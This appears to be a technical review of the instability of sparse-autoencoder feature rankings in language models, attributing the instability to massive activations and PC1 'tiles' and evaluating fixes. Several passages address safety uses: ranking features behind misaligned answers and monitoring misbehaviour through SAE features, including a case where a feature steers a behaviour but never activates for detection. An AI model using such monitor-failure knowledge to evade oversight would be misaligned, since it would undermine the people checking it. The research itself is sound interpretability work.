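The shortage of matches is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. In GPT-2, the figures for the top 50 and top 150 imply that about 66% of the features ranked 51st to 150th have a match, which is above the dictionary average. But a list of the top 100 would still have a lower match rate than the dictionary. When the researchers repeated the GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, 26% of the top 100 had a match, compared with 40% of the dictionary.

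The matching rule and the choice of text don't explain the low rates. One-to-one matching changed the ten-seed figure for the top 50 features by less than 0.3 percentage points. Resampling the articles gave a 95% interval of 4–8% for Pythia-1.4B.

### Massive activations

In language models, early feed-forward layers write very large values, called massive activations, into a few entries of the activation vector, usually at the first token of a text. Attention heads in later layers then direct much of their attention to that token, called an attention sink, regardless of its meaning.

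Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-text token before every text, so either the token or its position could cause the sink. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) separated the two by moving the special token to the 16th position. Both the special token and the new first token became sinks.

A few such activations can account for most of the variance. Suppose that ordinary activations lie about one unit from the average, in many directions, while 1% of tokens have activations 50 units long that all point the same way. The variance along that direction is about $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 50^2 \approx 25$, and the variance in all other directions totals about 1. PC1 then accounts for 96% of the variance, even though it mainly reflects 1% of tokens.

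Real models fit this pattern, but the positions of their massive activations differ. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, PC1's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It stayed at 92% in Pythia-1.4B and at 99.7% in Qwen, so those two models must also have massive activations at other positions.

In Gemma-2-2B, the share fell from 77% to 9% when the researchers ran the model without the beginning-of-text token. Similarly, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations in Gemma 2 only when that token was present. Gemma 3 models had them with or without the token, but they were smaller without it. A tokenizer setting that few people would think to report can therefore change how much of the variance captured by an SAE lies along PC1.

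### Two features that cancel

Since PC1 accounts for most of the variance, an SAE must reconstruct it almost exactly to get a low reconstruction error. It can do this with a single feature that points along PC1, or with several features that mostly point in other directions, provided that their components orthogonal to PC1 cancel.

Let $v$ be the unit vector along PC1, $u$ any unit vector perpendicular to it, and $av$ the activation to be rebuilt. Take two features with directions

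$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u, \qquad \cos^2\theta = 0.1.$$

Then $\cos\theta \approx 0.32$ and $\sin\theta \approx 0.95$. If both features are active with strength $a/(2\cos\theta) \approx 1.58a$, the first contributes $0.5a\,v + 1.5a\,u$ and the second contributes $0.5a\,v - 1.5a\,u$, which sum to exactly $av$.

| Features removed | PC1 signal left | Error off PC1 | Total squared error |
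|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $a$ | 0 | 0 |
| One | $0.5a$ | $1.5a$ | $2.5a^2$ |
| Both | 0 | 0 | $a^2$ |

Removing one feature loses half of the PC1 signal and leaves an off-axis error three times as large as that loss. Removing both does less harm, measured by squared error, than removing either one alone. An ablation ranking removes features one at a time, so it will give both a very high score, mostly because removing either one leaves the other's off-axis component uncancelled.

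The example does not determine $u$. If another training run uses a different perpendicular direction $u'$, the cosine between any feature from the first run and any from the second is $\cos^2\theta = 0.1$, far below the matching threshold. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs perfectly reconstruct an isolated signal like this one, and that the features of two such SAEs can be arbitrarily close to perpendicular. Features P, Q, R and S in the plane had the same ambiguity, but here $u$ can be chosen from hundreds of dimensions, and the signal is very large.

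### Evidence from the trained SAEs

Delisle and Tan call features that jointly rebuild PC1 in this way *tiles*. To find them, they grouped features by the squared cosine between each feature's direction and PC1. Features below 0.01 had matches in other runs at the ordinary rate for their dictionary. Features above 0.6 recurred in every run, but half of the dictionaries had none. The tiles lay between these values. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, and at most 2.6% had a match in another run. In GPT-2, features between 0.01 and 0.6 made up 94% of the top 50.

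To test whether broken cancellation causes the large ablation effects, the researchers split each top-50 feature's contribution into the part along PC1 and the remainder, and removed each part separately. In GPT-2, the 50 separate effects on the loss added up to 4.83 when the researchers removed whole features, 0.06 when they removed only the PC1 parts, and 4.71 when they removed only the remainders. The remainders alone accounted for at least 88% of the effect in Qwen, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1.4B, and 78% in Pythia-6.9B.

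They also measured the cancellation directly. For a group of PC1-aligned features, they added up the squared lengths of the off-axis contributions, then divided the total by the squared length of the contributions' sum. This ratio is about 1 for random groups of features, but it was 1.9 for Gemma-2-9B, the least affected model, and 457 for Qwen.

The example also implies that removing tiles together should do less damage than the sum of their individual scores. In GPT-2, removing 455 PC1-aligned features at once raised the loss by 2.4, half the total increase from removing the top 50 one at a time. The Pythia models show the same pattern, but Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B don't. Removing the whole group from those two also removes most of PC1, which both models depend on heavily. Deleting PC1 alone raised the loss from 2.6 to 8.4 in Qwen and from 2.6 to 4.6 in Llama.

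The problem does not occur where PC1 is weak. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, PC1 explains only 11% of the variance, and 96% of the top 50 features have a match without correction.

### Penalising strength

A feature that points along PC1 can reconstruct $av$ with a strength of $a$, while the two features in the example need a combined strength of $3.16a$. TopK training doesn't penalise the higher total, so it can use either solution. If this causes the instability, a small penalty on total strength should reduce it.

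In GPT-2, the largest penalty tested raised the share of top-50 features that recurred across training runs from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

The penalty raised the number of features in the intermediate range of alignment from 65 to about 1,300, whereas the simple account predicts that it would replace the tiles with one aligned feature. These intermediate features still filled 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now had a match, up from 3%. Even after the researchers removed the PC1 part of each direction, the average cosine between the top features and their best matches rose from 0.17 to 0.83. So the penalty seems to determine the off-axis directions as well, which the two-feature example doesn't explain.

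The penalty also needs careful tuning. In a second GPT-2 experiment, which limited the size of each training update, the same setting left the SAE with an average of one active feature per 20 tokens.

A more targeted test was to start one feature along PC1 and then train as usual, with no penalty. The typical number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. But reconstruction error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5% of the variance there.

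Comparisons between SAE types point to the same cause. Delisle and Tan trained ReLU SAEs, which penalise total activation strength, on eight models and found top-50 sharing rates of 95–100% in all of them. BatchTopK (which applies the TopK limit across a batch of tokens instead of to each token) and a version of JumpReLU did little better than TopK in most of the affected models, with rates between 9.5% and 33%.

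Feature sharing in Gated SAEs ranged from 11% in GPT-2 to 99% in Llama-3.1-8B. These SAEs have some parameters that determine whether a feature is active and others that affect only how strong it is, and the standard penalty doesn't affect the second kind. Adding a penalty on strength in GPT-2 raised sharing to 89% when the penalty could change only the strength parameters, but sharing stayed at 10% when it could act only through the encoder weights that influence both activation and strength. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that unpenalised strength causes low sharing.

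### Removing PC1

In the most thorough repair, Delisle and Tan subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on what remains, and add the component back to the reconstruction before passing it to the language model. The language model still receives the signal it needs for its attention sinks, but the SAE no longer has to represent it.

In the seven models with the problem, removing one principal component raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The ten most important features then recurred at 1.4 to 2.0 times the dictionary-wide rate in every model. Removing more components made little further difference. In Pythia-160M, sharing was 4% with none removed, 86% with one, and between 74% and 90% with up to 50.

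Reconstruction improved too, although the standard score hides how much. In Qwen, the ordinary SAE explains 99.96% of the variance, but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. If PC1 has a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained overall} \approx (1 - w_1) \times \text{unexplained outside PC1}.$$

With $w_1 = 0.999$, an SAE could score 99.9% even if it failed completely on everything except PC1. Removing PC1 lowered the error on the rest by a third for Qwen and by 0.8–4.9% for the other models. In three of the models examined, the ordinary SAEs used about 63 of their 64 active features on PC1 for tokens with massive activations.

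Across the whole dictionary, the proportion of features shared between seeds stayed between 44% and 68%. Removing PC1 therefore corrects which features rank highest but leaves the broader dependence on the seed largely unchanged.

### Excluding features afterwards

A team with an existing SAE can get nearly the same result without retraining if it drops every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01 and then ranks the rest. This removes 0.7–3.9% of the live features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur across training runs.

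The exclusion removes the features with the largest measured effects, and in GPT-2 the average effect of a top-50 feature falls from 0.097 to 0.013. Most of the effect removed came from the broken cancellation. But some of the excluded features might still carry information about the text, and one way to judge that risk is to test what PC1 itself carries. Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average value at its position in the text. The model's loss rose by less than 0.01 in GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and both Gemma models, so PC1 carries almost no information beyond position in those models. In Qwen, the loss rose from 2.6 to 4.4, so a safety team working with Qwen should look at what it has excluded.

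An even simpler fix for GPT-2 is to leave the first position out of the loss when ranking. This raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 70% with the same dictionaries. It is unlikely to help as much in Qwen or the larger Pythia models, whose massive activations aren't confined to the first position.

Some public dictionaries avoid part of the problem because of how their developers prepared the activations. *Gemma Scope* (2024) leaves out beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, and *Qwen-Scope* discards activations of extreme length. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), which describes OpenAI's earlier SAEs, rescales every activation to length 1, so that a massive activation counts no more than any other. In the *Gemma Scope* and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries that Delisle and Tan examined, the unexplained fraction outside PC1 was typically only 3–5% higher than the overall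 figure, but in *Gemma Scope 2* it was about twice as high. These figures measure only reconstruction, and nobody has reported top-50 sharing for the same dictionaries.

### Other ways of scoring importance

The instability may come from zeroing features, which is a drastic change. Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking with several other scores. In one kind of resample ablation, they replaced a feature's strength at every token with a value drawn from its strengths on other text, including zeros. In another, they replaced only its non-zero strengths and drew only from non-zero values. The table shows how much the top 50 features overlapped between training runs for ordinary SAEs.

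| Model | Zero ablation | Resampling at every token | Resampling only where active | Gradient × strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4% | 83% | 12.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 0% | 27.5% | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 0% | 52% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 8% | 96.5% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87% | 73% | 90% | 45.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 16% |

Resampling at every token is no help. A tile is inactive on most tokens, so the random draw is usually zero anyway.

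In GPT-2, resampling only where the feature is active nearly removes the problem. Sharing reaches 83%, compared with 85% when PC1 is also removed. This is probably because GPT-2's massive activations hardly vary between texts, so a tile's replacement strength is close to its real strength and the cancellation still occurs. In Pythia-1.4B, sharing is 27.5% and rises to 95.5% when PC1 is also removed.

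A team that plans to delete a feature still needs zero ablation, because this kind of resampling assigns zero to any feature that is equally strong whenever it appears.

The gradient scores are more worrying for safety work, because large dictionaries make gradients the practical choice. Under zero ablation, the Gemma models looked safe. With a gradient score, top-50 sharing falls from 92% to 16% in Gemma-2-9B and from 87% to 45.5% in Gemma-2-2B. Removing PC1 raises these only to 46.5% and 63%, so something else must also be making the gradient rankings unstable. Part of it may be approximation error, since integrated gradients reach 88% and 86.5% on the same two models with PC1 removed. (Both scores add up absolute values over tokens, so they may behave differently from a signed average.)

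### Steering with the corrected rankings

A feature list could be reproducible and still contain only useless features. To check, Delisle and Tan tried to change a model's choice between "is" and "are". From each top 50, they picked the five features that best shifted this choice, then set them to the strengths they have in a second sentence whose subject differs in number. They counted an edit as successful if the model switched verbs, and if it kept the original verb when the strengths came from a sentence with a different *non-subject* noun instead.

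| Model | Ordinary top 50 | PC1-aligned features excluded | PC1 removed in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 32% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 65% | 64% |

In four affected models, edits based on the ordinary ranking never worked, and neither did edits to randomly chosen features. In three of those models, editing some features from the corrected rankings did work. Doubling the size of the edit raised the success rate with the post-hoc ranking to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while the rate with the ordinary ranking stayed at or near zero. Replacing the post-hoc features with their closest matches from another seed's SAE changed success rates by less than half a percentage point.

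However, the benefit varied by model and task in a second round of tests, which edited the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation. On verb agreement, the post-hoc ranking did much better than the ordinary one in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B but slightly worse in Llama-3.1-8B. On indirect object identification, only GPT-2 gained more than about two points. The researchers had ranked features by their effect on Wikipedia text, so the top 50 might not have included features for either task.

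### How stable features can still carry most of the signal

These results seem to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that removing unstable features did much less damage than removing stable ones. But they drew the unstable features at random from well over a thousand, so if a handful had very large effects, a small draw would usually have missed them.

Across whole dictionaries, the two studies agree. Delisle and Tan found a rank correlation between importance and reproducibility of 0.11 to 0.19 in every model, so more important features recur slightly more often. The top 50 are less than 2% of GPT-2's live features, so the correlation would stay positive even if none of them had a match. This makes it a misleading guide to whether the top-ranked features recur, although it accurately describes the dictionary as a whole. For the same reason, Spearman's $\rho$ can be almost 1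 for two rankings with entirely different top features.

The two studies' data probably differed as well. The GPT-2 SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained explain 89% of the variance, while those of Delisle and Tan explain 99.6%. An SAE reaches the higher figure almost automatically when PC1 dominates, so massive activations probably made up much less of the variance in Gerasimov and colleagues' data. Text length could explain the difference. Delisle and Tan cut their texts off at 128 tokens, which makes first tokens common. When they evaluated a public Pythia-160M SAE, PC1 accounted for 88% of the variance on chunks of 128 tokens but 33% on chunks of 2,049 tokens.

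### Rankings for a specific behaviour

Ranking features by their effect on general loss gives high scores to those whose removal damages everything the model does. Safety researchers usually want the features behind one behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing subtract the scores for an acceptable answer from those for a misaligned one to cancel shared effects. Does this subtraction remove the tiles?

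The formula suggests that subtraction may not remove the effect of a massive activation in the prompt. The two answers share the prompt's activations, so subtraction changes only the gradient factor and leaves the projection $(a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i$ in place. If the massive activation is 50 units long, a tile with a squared cosine of 0.1 has a projection of about 16 on it, whereas no feature can have a projection larger than 1 on an ordinary activation one unit long. Even a small difference between the two gradients at that token could then put the tile near the top of the ranking.

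This is an inference from the formula, and there is a good argument against it. Language models rescale activations to a standard size before each attention and feed-forward block, so changing a massive activation by a fixed amount affects the output much less than changing an ordinary one by the same amount. An activation 50 times as long should have a gradient very roughly 50 times smaller, which would offset its large projection.

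Measurements of related scores suggest that the offset is incomplete. Delisle and Tan's gradient scores select tiles or other irreproducible features in all the affected models. *ADAG* (2026) traced how input tokens affect individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and excluded the beginning-of-text token because it received most of the attribution in later layers. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) scored input tokens on factual questions and found that the chat template received 36% of the attribution, much of it on the beginning-of-text token, while the question received 25%. However, none of these scores subtracts one answer from another, and the last two are for input tokens rather than SAE features.

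A separate reason to leave out the first token is that the activation there depends on that token alone. If every prompt opens with the same special token, the activation is identical for all of them and can't help explain why the model misbehaves on some prompts and not on others. The formula can still give a feature a high score based on that activation.

Delisle and Tan come closest to testing comparative methods. They compared a Pythia-1.4B checkpoint with the final model using crosscoders, which are SAEs that rebuild two sets of activations with one dictionary. Only 3% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, and removing PC1 from both sets of activations raised this to 93%. However, they ranked features by their contribution to rebuilding both sets, not by what differed between the two.

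*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. The study ranked SAE features by how much misalignment training had amplified or suppressed them, then classified the top 200 by hand. Most had no apparent connection to alignment and responded to particular tokens or to the structure of prompts and conversations. So a contrast designed to isolate misbehaviour can still select many generic features. The study does not show that these generic features are tiles, and the same alignment-relevant categories, such as sarcasm and manipulation, appeared in every model.

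Many of OpenAI's top features are probably not tiles, because they have recognisable meanings and work for steering, whereas tiles tend to be hard to describe. In GPT-2, one language model's descriptions of the 100 most important features predicted their activations no better than guessing, and another's did only moderately well. Both sets of scores improved when Delisle and Tan removed PC1. OpenAI may also have trained its two-million-feature SAE on rescaled activations, as it did its earlier ones, which would have made the SAE unlikely to learn tiles. Rescaling during training wouldn't fully protect the ranking, because the projection in the formula is still large for any direction partly aligned with PC1 unless OpenAI rescaled the activations there too.

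Dupre la Tour and Mossing don't report a comparison with a second SAE, and nobody else seems to have published one for a behaviour-specific attribution ranking. OpenAI could run two partial checks without retraining. It could compute the squared cosine between PC1 and each of the 100 selected features, and it could recompute the ranking without the tokens that have massive activations. If the same 100 features still ranked highest, tiles would be an unlikely explanation for the list, but only a second SAE could show whether the features recur.

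## Whether different features produce the same effect

If OpenAI trained a second SAE and got a largely different top 100, it could argue that the two lists describe the same computation in different terms. Gerasimov and colleagues offer some support for this, having found that unstable features span similar subspaces from one seed to the next. If removing the features on either list changed the model in the same way, the disagreement over individual features might not matter much.

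### What the reply would have to show

Suppressing two different feature lists can reduce misbehaviour by the same amount without having the same effect. Suppose a model misbehaves on 100 prompts, and suppressing either list fixes 60 of them. The two sets of 60 could share as few as 20 prompts, in which case suppressing one list would have a largely different effect from suppressing the other.

Removing different feature sets can stop the same behaviour but have different side effects. In the two-dimensional example, the activation was $(3, 1)$ and the behaviour depended only on the first coordinate. One dictionary's list would contain P alone, and removing P leaves $(0, 1)$. The other's would contain R and S, and removing both leaves $(0, 0)$. Both removals stop the behaviour, but removing R and S also deletes the second coordinate, which the model might need for something else.

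The team would have to show that suppressing either list changes the model's output in nearly the same way on each prompt, including output unrelated to the misbehaviour. The test should use prompts that weren't used to choose the features, and the effects of the two lists should match much more closely than those of unrelated lists of the same size.

Scores for whole dictionaries are a poor way to tell whether different features produce the same effect. The SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens shared very few features with their reference SAE but scored about as well on one benchmark. This benchmark ablates the features tied to one class of text and checks whether other classes are affected. But Chanin found that when it ablates 500 features at a time, scores fall during training, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one.

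No published study seems to have compared the joint effects of two attribution-ranked lists in this way. The closest test compares features one at a time.

### Ablating a feature and its match

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Karl Li ablated a feature of one SAE, separately ablated its match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compared how each ablation changed the model's output. The models were vision encoders, not language models. They split an image into patches and compute a vector for each patch at every layer.

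Li trained five SAEs for each of three combinations of encoder, layer and dictionary size. From every SAE, Li sampled 128 features at random and matched each one by decoder direction to a feature in each of the other four SAEs, which gives 2,560 pairs per combination.

Li zero-ablated each feature on every vector at one layer, then ran the later layers. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the encoder's final output after ablating feature $i$, and $\delta'_{\pi(i)}$ the change after ablating its match. The error for the pair, summed over 500 held-out images, is

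$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta'_{\pi(i)} - \delta_i\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_i\|^2}.$$

A pair passes if $\epsilon \le 0.25$, which means the difference between the two effects is at most half the size of the first effect. A match scores 1 if ablating it does nothing, and 0.25 if ablating it produces the right effect at half the strength. If the two effects differ in direction by more than 30 degrees, the pair fails regardless of their strengths.

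The table also shows how many pairs were close matches, meaning that both their decoder and their encoder directions had a cosine above 0.7.

| Setting | Pairs that pass | Close matches | Close matches that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 304 (12%) | 512 | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,057 (41%) | 1,338 | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 1,790 (70%) | 2,016 | 89% |

The tolerance affects these rates but not how the settings rank. Doubling it to 0.5 raises the lowest rate to 16% and the highest to 75%.

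Li fixed the tolerance before measuring these settings, and the controls suggest that it isn't too lenient. No pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features. When the second SAE was trained on random vectors with the same covariance as the real ones, one of 5,120 pairs passed. These controls are easy to beat, though. A dictionary of 6,144 random directions almost never contains one with a cosine above 0.2 to a given feature, so the random directions had practically no chance of passing.

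The results for poor matches are stronger evidence against OpenAI's hypothetical reply. None of the 3,814 pairs without a close match passed. Li also tried replacing the first feature with a weighted sum of all the second SAE's features, with weights fitted on separate images. For features without a close match, this worked for at most 11 pairs in any setting.

The plane offers a possible explanation for why the whole dictionary can fail to replace one feature even though the two dictionaries cover the same space. P contributes $(3, 0)$ to the activation $(3, 1)$, and R and S can reproduce this if we multiply their contributions by 0.75 and 1.5. P also contributes $(3, 0)$ to the activation $(3, 2)$, but there the multipliers have to be 0.6 and 3. No fixed pair of multipliers works for both activations, although removing P and Q together always has the same effect as removing R and S together.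 A stable subspace therefore guarantees a stable effect only when each list covers the whole subspace. An attribution ranking would not meet this condition here, because it would select P without Q.

Li's test does not settle whether two ranked lists could have the same joint effect on one behaviour. It used randomly sampled features and compared the encoder's entire output, which is a stricter standard than a safety team may need.

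### A cheaper test at the edited layer

Running the later layers for every ablation is slow, so Li also compared what the two features add at the edited layer itself. The same error formula then simplifies to

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine between the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine between the features' activation strengths across all patches, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The error is small only if the features point the same way, are active in the same places and are about equally strong.

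The usual matching threshold, a cosine of 0.7, is too low by this measure. The error is at least $1 - c^2$ for any $r$ and $\rho$, so at a cosine of 0.7 it is at least 0.51, twice the tolerance. A pair needs a cosine of at least 0.87 to pass. When Li fitted a rule that used only the features' directions, the best threshold for the decoder cosine was 0.96.

The test at the edited layer predicted the wrong outcome for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for the rule based on directions. At DINOv2's layer 6, the test added about 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the later layers added 1.08 seconds. Li devised the test after seeing the main results, but it kept its advantage on new images and on a second sample of features. It can still miss a real difference. On new images, one pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer but 0.45 at the output.

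Nobody seems to have run this test on a language model. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies features that respond to a single token in six language models. Deleting one usually lowered the model's score for that token, but the effect depended on which family of sparse autoencoders the feature came from. In the LlamaScope family, the token returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96–98% of the time. Features with the same apparent meaning can evidently differ in how much the model depends on them.

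### Matched directions that never activate

Two features can share a decoder direction but activate on different inputs. Li created an extreme case by copying each SAE and reassigning the encoder weights among its features. Every feature in the copy had a partner with a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but no pair passed the output test.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a similar mismatch in unaltered SAEs. The study used a small artificial network that compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. For each of the 22, Bal took the SAE feature with the highest absolute cosine similarity and checked whether it activated on inputs containing only that known feature. In a well-trained TopK SAE, all 22 had a match above 0.90, but two of the matching SAE features, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, never activated in 500 attempts.

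The cause was the way the network stores its features. It had put some pairs in opposite directions along one axis, which does little harm if they rarely occur together. The SAE learned one direction for each such axis. Since its activation strengths can't be negative, that SAE feature responds to one member of the pair and never to the other. An absolute cosine treats opposite directions as identical, so it reports a near-perfect match for both. (The PW-MCC used by Song and colleagues has the same weakness.)

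In a deliberately degraded SAE, 3 of the 18 matches above 0.90 never activated. Bal's abstract reports 77%, but that figure comes from an earlier run and covers all 22 matched pairs, of which 17 never activated and most were evidently below 0.90. Some of the inactive features had the right sign and pointed in roughly the right direction, but other features filled the limited number of active places.

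Ablating the five inactive matches had no effect, but steering with any of them, by adding its direction with the correct sign, moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the average other output. A developer could therefore use such a feature to control a behaviour but fail to detect the behaviour by monitoring that feature.

An artificial network can't show how common this is in language models. Bal also checked a public GPT-2 SAE against 83 concepts, but only seven had a match even at a threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven never activated.

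### Several explanations of the same network

More than one explanation may fit even perfect measurements. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their circuits consist of neurons and connections, not SAE features.

Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and combine the results.

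Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit as a separate network. They found 85 that made no errors, and each had on average 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that respond to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps should. They found 159 perfect ways to map the steps onto neurons, including some for each algorithm.

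The counts probably overstate the variety, because a perfect circuit with a connection added that does nothing is counted as another perfect circuit. But the two algorithms are different explanations of how the network works, and the test gave no basis for choosing between them.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when the same network had to compute several functions at once, which should leave less spare capacity. Language models are much larger than these networks and also do far more, so it isn't obvious whether they would have more interpretations or fewer.

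*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes estimation error, which is variation between samples and training runs, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well. Collecting more data wouldn't fix non-identifiability. The paper argues that redundant mechanisms are a major cause of it and recommends more targeted interventions to tell them apart.

Redundancy can also make comparisons between two lists misleading. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ can each produce a behaviour alone. The lists $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ then reproduce it equally well, but if either is suppressed, the other can still produce it. So if two lists are each *sufficient* for a misbehaviour, there is reason to doubt that suppressing one will stop it.

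Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. That seems right for steering, but it is less helpful to a developer who wants to argue that a misbehaviour has a particular cause and that training has removed it.

### Random models and random dictionaries

Researchers often defend a feature by saying that it has a clear meaning. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this defense by training SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, descriptions written by a language model predicted the activations of these features about as well as they did for features from trained models.

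Features from random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every layer, while features from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract a feature is as well as how easy it is to describe.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. The table shows their results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single feature identifies a concept. Causal editing swaps feature values between, for example, "Tokyo" and "Paris", so that the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

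| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. The fully random decoder does badly at causal editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it leaves other facts alone. Over three seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

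The most successful baseline is also only partly random. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which leaves up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to learn. It is still a useful example for comparing feature lists. If two such SAEs started from different seeds and learned the same thing in the free part, matching features would have a cosine of only about 0.36. The SAEs would share almost no features by the usual standard, yet both could edit facts as well as a trained SAE.

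So different features can have the same joint effect. But the causal-editing test learns which of 73,728 features to swap, and with that many to combine, a good result is weak evidence about any one of them. A team that defends two different lists because they have the same joint effect should check whether equally long lists from a partly random dictionary do as well.

One reply to these results is that some measures are bad. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compared trained SAEs for a vision model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Three measures based on labelled concepts clearly separated the trained SAEs from these baselines. Other measures hardly changed, and one gave the untrained SAE a better score. Better measures would help, but an untrained SAE is an easier baseline to beat than an SAE with a trained encoder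 and a mostly random decoder.

Recurrence across seeds is harder for random dictionaries to achieve, since two random decoders share no features. But even a list that recurs can be wrong. Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some far rarer than others. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%, almost all of them among the most common. Another seed would probably find the same common features again, so a ranking built on such a dictionary could be very stable and still never include the rare feature that causes a rare misbehaviour.

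*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole analysis on a randomised network to see what results it gives when there is nothing to find. A random language model has no misaligned answers to explain, so this test can't be applied directly to OpenAI's ranking. A closer equivalent would be to swap the "misaligned" and "acceptable" labels in a random half of the 35 pairs. If the top features scored as highly as before, the ranking would not be detecting misalignment.

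### Which safety claims survive

Suppose a team does show that its two lists share few features but have the same joint effect on new prompts.

A capacity claim survives, but steering had already established it.

An identity claim holds only for the part of the activations that both lists remove, not for a single "provocative" feature. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to suppress the behaviour.

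If suppressing two different feature lists has the same effect, that is little evidence that either list is complete. If suppressing each list cuts misbehaviour from 40% of answers to 5%, both may be missing whatever causes the remaining 5%. If suppressing each cuts it to zero, the second result adds nothing to what the first had already shown.

The joint effect of an ablation is the wrong evidence for monitoring, because it doesn't establish that the two lists become active on the same transcripts. A team that wants to move a monitor to a new SAE should run both versions on the same transcripts and compare the alarms. Single features that pass Li's test are better candidates, since they usually activate in the same places and at similar strengths as their matches. But few features may pass. At DINOv2's layer 6, only 50 of the 640 sampled features passed with their matches in all four other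 SAEs.

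## Stability selection and confidence intervals for ranks

A Jaccard index, for which Méloux and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.8, describes a list as a whole, not which of its 100 features another sample of prompts would pick again. Statisticians developed most of the tools for this to find relevant genes or to rank institutions. One kind counts how often each item makes the list when the data change, and the other gives each item a range of plausible ranks.

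### Counting how often a feature makes the list

The best-known counting method comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*. For a ranked feature set, it works like this:

1. Draw half of the prompts at random, without repeats.
2. Rank the features on that half alone and keep the top $k$.
3. Do this about 100 times and record the fraction of half-samples in which each feature made the top $k$. This is its selection frequency.
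4. Keep every feature whose selection frequency is at least $\pi$, a threshold usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried the method on 115 bacterial samples, using the activity of 4,088 genes to predict vitamin production. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real connection between those genes and the vitamin. They then ran the lasso, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero. A single run on all the data did not distinguish three of the six intact genes from the shuffled ones. When they ranked the genes by selection frequency instead, the top four were all intact.

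Two statistics from earlier sections also use selection frequencies. Nogueira and colleagues calculate their chance-corrected agreement from them, and the reappearance probability of Gerasimov and colleagues is a frequency over retrained dictionaries.

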